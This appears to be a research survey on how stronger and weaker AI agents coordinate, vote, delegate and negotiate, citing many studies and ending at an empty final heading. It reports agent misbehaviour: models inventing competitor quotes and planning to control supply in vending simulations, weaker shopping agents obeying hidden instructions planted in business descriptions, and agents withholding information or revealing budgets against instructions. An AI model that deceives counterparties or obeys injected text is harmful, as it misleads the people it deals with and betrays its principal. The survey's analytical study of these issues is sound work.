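The idea that a strong agent should plan for its partner's mistakes is older than the chess work. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, pointed out that self-play hides this need in competitive games, because an agent that plans for perfect play does better than expected when its opponent makes a mistake. In one of their examples, it gets 7 points instead of the expected 3. In a cooperative game, the agent aims for a result worth 8 points that requires a good reply from its partner. When the partner makes a mistake, both receive 1 point, the worst result available.

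Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup for 20 points. The researchers recorded people playing together in five kitchens, about 16 games in each, and trained a program to imitate them. They trained one agent alongside that program, and others by self-play or with a population of similar agents.

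Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation human scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited for its soup while the person filled the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen they kept walking into people until the people gave way.

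Collecting human games is slow. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided it with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score, and finished. A new agent then learned to work with all 96 saved versions. These partners never changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

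Most of the improvement came from training with unfinished partners. Paired with a program that imitated people, the new agent and its partner delivered 10.6 dishes a game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with finished partners. With partners that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0, which is less surprising because the untrained partners in the agent's training had behaved in much the same way. In a study with 114 people, teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more dishes than teams with any other agent tested, and people preferred it as a partner.

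Later work narrowed these conclusions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who only wants to cook tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, producing mixed soups worth nothing. Its training partners had differed in skill and habits, but all had the same goal. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained an agent on deliberately different conventions. In tests with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to do better than an expert human partner.

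*OvercookedV2* raised a more basic objection. It found that most failures with new partners in the original game occurred because the partners led agents into situations they had never seen in self-play. Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. The explanation would also account for why partly trained partners are so useful, since a bad cook leaves the kitchen in many odd states. The advice to train with weak partners still holds, but these studies are weaker evidence than they once seemed that agents learn to understand a partner's limits.

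### The maze

Unlike the cooks and chess players, language models can talk to each other, and Davidson and colleagues used maze experiments to test whether talking closes the gap. The mazes were six-by-six grids in which about 30% of the cells were walls, and each agent had a different half of the map. The agents had to agree on every move and had 50 turns. If the shortest route was eight steps and they stopped two steps from the goal, they scored 0.75.

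Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models alone on mazes, first with the full map and then with the two half-maps, before pairing each with a copy of itself. About half were nearly perfect alone with the full map, and most could at least partly solve the mazes from the half-maps. Almost all did worse in pairs, though GPT-5 was an exception, with a paired score of 0.99. The drop was especially large for small models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them). GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies reached the goal together only 1% of the time.

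Pairs of unequal strength mostly scored between the two models' scores with their own copies:

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger starts | Weaker starts | Two copies of stronger | Two copies of weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 nano | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Grok 3 mini, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
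| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Which model spoke first clearly mattered for o3 and Grok 3 mini, while the differences in the other rows are within the margins of error. When o3 opened, it set out a complete coordinate system, gave its starting position, asked about the cells it could not see and proposed what to do next. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, it explained only what the symbols on its map meant. In response, o3 partly copied this style and planned one step at a time, and the pair reached the goal in 31% of mazes, compared with 52% when o3 opened.

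The Gemini row shows that the most capable model is not always the best partner. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote very short messages, which another copy of itself could follow. The less capable but more verbose Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.71 when it opened with Flash-Lite, well above Pro's 0.54.

Davidson and colleagues' remedy is relay inference, in which the strong model opens the conversation and a second copy of the weak model then takes its place. A single opening message from o3 raised the weak models' scores substantially, even though o3 had seen only half the map by then and could not have given them the answer. Bringing in o3 to rescue two weak models worked less well the longer they had been talking.

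### Tests with newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeated parts of this work, and both found a loss from working in pairs. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 32 puzzles. The weakest models lost about half their solo score when they worked with a copy of themselves, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, for which the loss may be even smaller.

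The advantage of letting the stronger model start did not reappear when Sun and colleagues paired the very small GPT-4.1 nano with three strong models, in both orders. With Sonnet 4.5, the pair scored 0.73 whichever model started. With GPT-5, it scored 0.71 when GPT-5 started and 0.76 when nano did. Three pairs is a small sample, but the results suggest that the content of the first message matters more than which model sends it.

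These mixed pairs still did far better than two copies of nano, which scored 0.35. By contrast, *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a strong and a weak agent together did about as well as two weak ones on mathematics, programming and route-planning problems, because the weak agent could not follow the strong one's complicated reasoning.

The disagreement probably arises because the tasks differ in which agent can finish the job. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, either agent could give the final answer, so the strong one could collect its partner's facts and solve the puzzle itself. *GPTNT* (2026) ruled this out by using a bomb-disposal game in which an Expert has the manual but only a Defuser can touch the bomb. Success rates across 25 pairings of models ranged from 6.4% to 40.9%. They depended more on the Defuser than on the Expert, and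 a strong Expert could not make up for a weak Defuser.

### What the stronger agent can do

The stronger agent can simplify the work it hands over. The chess results are the best argument for this, because compatible players won even though the tag-team rules forbade both talking and taking over. Whether simplifying is worthwhile depends on how often the partner will have to continue the work. Suppose the reorganised payments module saves the strong agent half an hour on each later change it makes, but adds two hours of confusion to each change the test-writer makes. The reorganisation then saves time overall only if the test-writer makes fewer than one in five of those changes.

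Taking over avoids the handover, and it makes sense when the partner contributes only information that the stronger agent lacks. It fails when only the partner has the necessary access, as with the Defuser. It also uses the stronger agent's time, and saving that time is usually the reason for giving part of the work to a cheaper model.

Leaving slack means planning for a partner that is slow or has to try again. One of Carroll and colleagues' agents planned the best joint route through the kitchen but did badly, largely because it expected its partner to move as efficiently as itself. If the test-writer fails at 30% of tasks and the schedule allows a second attempt, both attempts will fail only 9% of the time, provided that somebody notices the first failure and the attempts are independent. The extra time doesn't help if the test-writer misreads the instruction the same way both times.

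Explaining a recommendation takes little effort, but more explanation is not always better. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) let agents pass their full responses to each other in a similar maze task, and success fell close to zero. One of the models, GPT-5.4 nano, solved more than 85% of the same mazes alone. Bare recommendations give too little information, because an agent that says "go right" could be 51% sure or 99% sure.

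Shi and colleagues had agents send probabilities instead. This mostly worked no better than sending bare recommendations until a small program, trained on 100 solved mazes, adjusted the probabilities to match how often each model had been right. Success rates then at least doubled. For nano, though, a crude rule against moving up or left did about as well, since 97% of correct moves went down or right. Much of nano's gain therefore came from removing an obvious error, not from sharing its uncertainty more precisely.

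Telling agents how to communicate also helps. Sun and colleagues told both agents to state only facts they had, ask for missing ones, combine the two views in writing and recheck the answer before accepting it. This recovered about 38% of the loss. The stronger agent also has to share its information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that several widely used models understood a task but still withheld information their partners needed, even though sharing it carried no penalty and their instructions were to maximise the group's earnings. A small bonus for sharing largely fixed this.

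In the repository, a useful explanation for the test-writer might be three sentences long, covering which function changed, one example input with its correct output, and the case the strong agent is unsure about.

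## Combining the judgements of stronger and weaker agents

Before the maintainers of the payments library release the repaired version, they might ask all three agents whether it is safe and go with the majority. Suppose the agent that fixed the bug gets such questions right 90% of the time, while the test-writer and the agent that sorts bug reports each get them right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the maintainers would do better to ask only the strongest agent.

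### Giving better agents more weight

The majority overrules the strongest agent only when both weak agents vote against it. This replaces a right answer with a wrong one in 14.4% of cases (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) and a wrong answer with a right one in 3.6% (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6). Majority voting is therefore 10.8 percentage points less accurate than the strongest agent alone.

The maintainers can avoid the loss by weighting the votes. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely at the outset. An agent with accuracy $p$ is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely to vote yes when yes is right as when no is right. If the agents err independently, these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

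$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is +1 if agent $i$ votes yes and −1 if it votes no, and the best decision is yes whenever the sum is positive. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions.

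The strong agent's weight is 2.20 and each weak agent's is 0.41, so the strong agent outvotes the two weak ones. When both disagree with it, the odds are still 4 to 1 that it is right. It would take six such weak agents, all agreeing, to overrule it.

With these weights the team is right 90% of the time, the same as its best member, because the weak votes never change the result. Two colleagues of equal accuracy improve on this only when each is right more than 75% of the time. If both were right 80% of the time, even a plain majority would be right 92.8% of the time. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) recommends weights of this kind for combining the answers of large and small language models, and notes that a plain majority is best when all the agents are equally accurate.

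The maintainers don't know the true accuracies, so they must estimate them from past work. An agent that has been right ten times out of ten would get an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record lowers that weight to 2.40. Precise weights take a lot of data. Berend and Kontorovich's guarantee would need about 4,900 graded answers from the strong agent to put its weight within 0.5 of the right value, a gap roughly equal to that between 90% and 94% accuracy. The guarantee is conservative, and fewer answers would often be enough, but most agents in a repository will have far fewer than 4,900.

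### Agents that make the same mistakes

The assumption of independent errors is a bigger problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two agents are wrong together:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

The two error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. If the two weak agents err independently, both are wrong 16% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong 25% of the time, and the accuracy of the three-agent majority falls from 79% to 72% even if the strong agent's errors remain independent of theirs. When the weak agents agree, their combined weight should also be 0.58 instead of 0.81, so the second weak vote adds less than half as much as the first.

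The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A simple formula converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

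The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's 72.0% only to 72.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these sentences are ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

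Other tests gave similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

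Adding more agents does not solve this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives a minimum error rate that remains however many models vote. Under its assumptions, if half of the variation in whether an agent errs comes from a factor common to all agents, the combined vote of an unlimited number of agents that are each right 60% of the time would still be wrong 36% of the time.

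Choosing models from different makers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true, then compared pairs of models. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. How accurate each model was mattered more than who made it.

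Variety seems to help when the members are about equally good. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested every trio from a pool of 15 models on a hard multiple-choice test, and the majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member. But among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points. A vote also cannot pick a right answer that no member gave. On one set of maths problems, all 67 models failed the same 5.2%. On a set of science questions, the models almost never all failed together when the questions were multiple-choice, but they all failed together on 12.7% of them when they had to write their own answers. Most work in a repository is also open-ended.

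### Teams that discuss before deciding

Agents can also argue before they vote, which gives the expert a chance to persuade the others. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether the others let the expert persuade them in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Models in teams of four gave individual opinions, talked for four rounds, then took a majority vote on the final answers.

Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In two, the team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, the team ranked candidates for student president using facts spread across the members. The researchers gave one member all the expert information. In one condition, the others didn't know who the expert was. In another, the prompt named the expert and told everyone to adopt the expert's whole ranking, change it only for a clear reason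 and avoid averaging.

On the Moon task, the expert alone had an error of about 15, counted as the total number of places by which items were out of position. Teams had an error of 25.1 when they didn't know who the expert was and 25.4 when they did. Naming the expert also made little difference on the yacht task. It helped on the student election task, where the teams' error fell from 6.1 to 4.6, but the expert alone still had a lower error of about 2.6.

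When all four members had the expert information, the team's error on the Moon task was 16.2, close to a single expert's. The loss appeared when three of the four members knew less, so discussion itself did not cause it.

Pappu and colleagues then gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five standard tests. Here the expert could change from one question to the next. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

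| Test | Vote without discussion | Team, expert unknown | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

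The paper's headline loss of between 6.3% and 41.1% makes the teams that didn't know the expert look worse than they were, because it compares them with the last column, a score that only a perfect judge of who is right on each question could reach. Those teams scored at most two points below the best single model on four of the tests and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. Teams that knew the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but the researchers had used the correct answers to identify the expert, which a real team couldn't do. Talking beat voting without discussion on every test.

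Transcripts of the ranking tasks suggest that the expert's knowledge got lost because teams compromised instead of deferring to the expert. In one, the expert explained that a heating unit should not move up the list because the spacesuits already control temperature, but a colleague proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and student tasks, teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further behind the expert, and teams whose non-experts deferred more did better. The pattern on the yacht task was similar but too weak to be sure of. Larger teams also did worse relative to the expert, as one would expect if members simply averaged their views, since the expert would have a quarter of the influence in a team of four and an eighth in a team of eight.

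Compromising limits a bad member's influence just as much. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, results on the two survival tasks barely changed. They ran only three trials per condition. No member of those teams had expert information, so it is unclear whether a team could resist a saboteur and use an expert at the same time. The ranking tasks used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable causes the compromising, but they did not test this.

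Better instructions help up to a point. An automated search for a better prompt cut the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, but largely by telling the team to copy the expert, which leaves little reason to have a team. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites a study in which explicit reliability rankings shifted influence between agents. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) argues that discussion can beat a single agent if more competent agents have more influence. Agents cannot see competence directly, so they have to rely on signs such as how confident another agent sounds.

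### Relying on a weaker agent's summary

Many systems avoid voting by using an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and hands parts of it to sub-agents. The orchestrator makes the final decision, but it often relies on reports from cheaper, weaker sub-agents. If it never sees the material a sub-agent read, it cannot use its better judgement to correct the sub-agent's misreading.

Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, using partly misleading sources. In the central tests, strong orchestrators that read the sources themselves almost never accepted the false claim. When they relied on a weaker sub-agent's summary, the system took on much of the weaker model's error rate. A sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator added little error, and delegation did no harm when the sources were sound. The weaker models' summaries often omitted details that would have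 made the orchestrator suspicious. Orchestrators also took about half as many steps when they delegated, so they may have checked less, but the experiment could not establish that this caused the errors.

The title overstates the result a little, because some systems made far fewer errors than their weakest member did alone. The researchers also deliberately chose material that a careful reader would catch and a careless one would miss. Delegation made less difference where the orchestrator failed by itself. The effect did not appear in a code repository, where the orchestrator could check a claim with a quick search.

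A sub-agent can pass on the wrong information even when nobody has misled it. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested main agents that had to collect facts from honest colleagues. One colleague sometimes answered a slightly different question, for instance by giving April's security clearance when the decision depended on March's. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell from 96.7% with reliable colleagues to 90.7% with the mismatched answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 98.7% to 45.8%. In more than half of its attempts, Sol never asked for a correction. A strong model's own score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will notice a colleague's mistake.

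### Choosing how much to check

Weighting agents by their record requires graded past work, and the gain may be small if the agents share their errors. It also gives up some of the protection against sabotage that equal votes provide. Under equal votes, a saboteur among three agents needs an ally, but if somebody tampers with an agent that has a weight of 2.20, that agent can decide the outcome alone. The maintainers could cap every agent's weight, but they would then sometimes overrule the expert when it was right.

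A summary is safer if its evidence comes with it. If the test-writer reports that all the payment tests pass, it can attach the list of tests and the log of the run. *The Harness Effect* (2026) describes a system in which a sub-agent returns a short summary with its citations, so the orchestrator does not have to hold everything the sub-agent read. This takes some storage and a fairly consistent format, and it helps only if somebody reads the cited material.

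Checking another agent's answer takes time and money. In Huang and colleagues' study, Opus needed 4.0 rounds of questions to deal with a mismatched answer, up from 2.2. A smaller model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, used 4.3 rounds and was right only 45.5% of the time, so more rounds do not guarantee a better result. Wang and Mannby found that having the orchestrator read the original record nearly eliminated the errors. In a small test, asking the sub-agent to quote the record, or just warning that the sources might be unreliable, also helped a great deal.

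The reason to delegate is that cheap models can cost a tenth as much as strong ones for the same amount of text, and having the strong model check everything would remove that saving. Suppose reading all the material costs $10 with a strong model and $1 with a cheap one. If the strong model rereads only the most important fifth, the total is $3. That saves $7 of the $9 that full delegation would save, provided the orchestrator can tell which fifth matters most.

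Cheap agents are often good enough. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes an orchestrator that creates sub-agents as it needs them. The system scored 80.0% at an average cost of $0.79 per task with Gemini 3 Flash, and 67.9% at $0.14 with DeepSeek-V3.2. The more expensive version is worth the extra 65 cents per task only if a failure costs more than about $5. Saving money on the orchestrator is riskier. When the small Qwen3-8B orchestrated Gemini sub-agents, the score fell to 57.0%.

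In the repository, a weaker agent can sort the bug reports, because a mistake there usually takes a minute to correct. The stronger agent should read the test log itself before a release that will handle customers' payments.

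## Dealing with a weaker party whose interests differ

The agents in the payments repository all want the library to work, so a strong agent gains when a weak one does better. In a sale, though, the buyer and seller want different prices. If the library's owner sends an agent to buy a security audit, and the audit firm leaves its bargaining to a cheap, weaker model, the owner gets a lower price at the firm's expense. Researchers have measured such losses in simulated sales, in supply contracts and in a small market for real goods.

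### What weaker agents lose

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of real cars, electronics and houses. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost and only the buyer received its budget, which ranged from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail.

To measure the effect of unequal ability, the researchers first put DeepSeek-R1, one of the better bargainers, on both sides. They then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen2.5 models, and compared the 39 deals that every pairing completed. Weak buyers paid between 1% and 2% more, and weak sellers took in between 7% and 14% less. The sellers' figures are for revenue, so their profits fell by a larger percentage. If a dealer paid $24,000 for a car and could have sold it for $30,000, selling it for 14% less cuts the profit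 by 70%.

Some weak agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget. The buyers revealed it, although their prompts told them not to unless necessary, and the sellers then quoted a price close to it.

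These were weak models even in 2025. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested newer ones from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the pairs reached a deal 98.9% of the time and earned 95.4% of the maximum joint profit.

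Pairing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini did not reduce the joint profit, but it changed who got it:

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share of joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |

The stronger model did better in both roles. As the seller, it earned an average of $931 from the weaker model, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 also held out about 0.4 rounds longer as a seller.

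### Patience, and why rank is a poor guide

Holding out is only one of two kinds of patience in the study. The other is a number that Liang and Xu put in the prompts, called a discount factor. An agent with a factor of 0.9 values a dollar agreed in the next round at 90 cents now, and one with a factor of 0.4 values it at 40 cents. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of bargaining, the side that makes the first offer should receive

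$$x = \frac{1-\delta_1}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}\Big|_{\text{roles swapped}} = \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

of the joint profit, where $\delta_1$ is its own discount factor and $\delta_2$ is the other side's.

The last fraction is the one to use for calculations, and the first is the same expression with the two sides exchanged. An agent with a factor of 0.9 that opens against one with a factor of 0.4 should get 94%. If the agent with the factor of 0.4 opens instead, it should get 16%.

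The patient side got the larger share of the profit, as theory predicts, but the split was more even than predicted. Buyers got 71% when they were the patient side and 40% when the seller was. The announced patience numbers account for 90% of the variation in shares explained by the experiment's design, but the design explained only about 15% of all the variation. The principal sets this kind of patience, so the result doesn't show that stronger models are naturally more patient. Liang and Xu also told each agent the other's patience number, which a real negotiator would rarely know.

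When models from different companies negotiated, a model's rank did not predict which side would do better. In matches between the three companies' best models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took only 27% as a seller. Giving both sides the same model does not guarantee an even split either. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer took 91%.

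Rank was a much better guide to serious errors. The agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. The three companies' best models never accepted one when they negotiated with their own copies, and they agreed to only three in 1,440 matches with each other, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. The three weakest models reached a loss-making deal in 19.2% of negotiations with their own copies. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the three that reasons before answering, was 2.9%.

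Strong agents might take even more if they made good use of what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour and warranty. They scored each agent's outcome from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal). Giving the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40.

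The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood what the buyer wanted, but it tended to offer those things without asking for enough in return. Having both agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much price mattered to either side. That fits Liang and Xu's account of Gemini 3 Pro, which opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the profit. A high opening demand and a willingness to wait may therefore matter more than insight into the other party, at least for now. Cosentino and colleagues saw similar results with DeepSeek-R1, but both models are well behind the best of late 2026.

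### Markets run by laboratories

A market exposes a weak agent to many sellers, some of them dishonest. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. The customers' agents looked for a restaurant or contractor that offered everything the customer wanted at a low price. In some trials, a business advertised fake awards or reviews, or hid text in its description telling the customer's agent to choose it.

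Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these tricks, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business with the hidden instruction. But every model tested, even the strong ones, favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. A business could gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price. The customers were synthetic, so the study cannot show whether a person would have noticed.

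Project Deal, a market that Anthropic ran for its staff, provides some evidence on that question. For the same item, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than one running on the smaller Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. In two versions of the market, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer, for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

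The participants did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. They had seen their results from all four versions of the market before answering.

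This is suggestive, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference. The fairness scale also ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so deals unfair in opposite directions could average to 4. Still, a person who sees a bike sell for $38 has no obvious way to know that a better agent would have got $65.

Telling a weak agent to bargain harder may not help much. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once it accounted for what sellers had asked for. In *Project Swap* (2026), a market where employees exchanged books, Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times and similarly found that the choice of model affected the outcome more than the instructions did. Liang and Xu's patience setting had a large effect, probably because, unlike an instruction to negotiate hard, it changed what a delay was worth to the agent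 and the other side knew about it.

### The case for hard but honest bargaining

An agent that gives the other side a better price than necessary gives away its principal's money. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individuals, turns the law of agency into duties a program can check, none of which requires the agent to concede more than necessary. The agent must never accept terms worse than its principal's limit, must ask before exceeding its authority, and must keep its principal's secrets. It must also make no false claims and keep trying when the other side stonewalls.

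The weaker party can also refuse a deal. If both agents reject every deal that would leave their principals worse off, even a lopsided deal is better for both than no deal. An agent that made concessions whenever its opponent looked weak would also encourage opponents to pretend to be weak, as some people already do with cooperative machines.

This kind of bargaining should be honest, but strong models are often dishonest when their instructions reward profit. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run simulated vending-machine businesses. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could control the supply. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also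 invented competitors' quotes.

Small models also sometimes invent alternative offers. In a simulated house sale in *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini did so in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

Good behaviour may reduce profits. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that had dropped most of its predecessors' deceptive tactics and also performed worse, but one model's results are not enough to establish that dropping the tactics caused the worse performance. In a competitive version of the same simulation, GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to its suppliers and still made more money than Opus 4.7.

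The weak point in the case for hard bargaining is its assumption that the other agent will refuse a bad deal. More than a third of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in a loss for one side, contrary to explicit instructions. The model's consent is therefore poor evidence that a deal is good for its owner, and consent does least to justify hard bargaining when the gap in ability is widest.

### The case for a duty of care

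In January 2022 the Highway Code, which covers England, Scotland and Wales, introduced a hierarchy of road users in which those who can do the most harm in a collision have the greatest responsibility to reduce the danger to others. This applies most strongly to drivers of lorries and buses, then to van drivers, car drivers and motorcyclists. Cyclists and horse riders have the same kind of responsibility towards pedestrians. Everyone remains responsible for their own safety, so a pedestrian who steps out without looking is still at fault. A court can consider a breach of the hierarchy rule when deciding who is liable, although the breach is not an offence in itself.

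The same reasoning would give a strong negotiator more responsibility than a weak one. It can usually prevent a bad outcome easily, since it understands the contract and the other agent may not. Restraint also serves a wider interest. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people consistently proposed fair trades although the rules did not reward this. The paper warns that repeated dealings with agents that take as much as they can may erode this habit.

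But the comparison with roads has limits. A lorry driver who waits for a cyclist loses a few seconds, but when a negotiating agent concedes $500, the person it works for loses the money. The driver can also see that a lorry is heavier than a bicycle, whereas an agent has to guess how competent its opponent is, and Liang and Xu's results suggest that even the model's name would be an unreliable clue.

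These differences support a narrower duty. A strong agent should avoid causing the other side a loss it can foresee, but it need not split the gains equally. Under this rule, an agent could sell a bike for $65 instead of $38 but could not charge a confused buyer more than the list price. Other cases are harder. Futurism reported that in an earlier Andon Labs simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 sold snacks to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. The competitors may have been better off with expensive stock than with none, so the narrow duty would probably allow the sale, though many people would call it exploitation.

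Developers have not settled the question either. According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

### Disclosure and confirmation

The stronger side could disclose which model it uses. Nobody in these studies tested whether that helps the weaker side, and a buyer who learns the seller has a better agent still needs a way to get a better price. Disclosure by the weaker side can be risky. Zhu and colleagues' buyers paid too much after revealing their budgets, while Cosentino and colleagues' buyers did better when the seller knew their priorities. The two experiments used different models, but they suggest an agent should be more willing to reveal its priorities than its budget.

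Confirming unusual terms has stronger indirect support. A simple program could compare each price with the buyer's budget and each contract with its expected profit, and ask the principal about any that fail. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weak models, although they measured only the errors, not how well a check would prevent them. The weaker side has to run most of these checks, because the stronger side doesn't know its limits. The stronger agent can still ask for confirmation when a term looks odd. This takes one message, but asking about every deal would remove much of the point of having an agent.

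### Refusing to profit from evident mistakes

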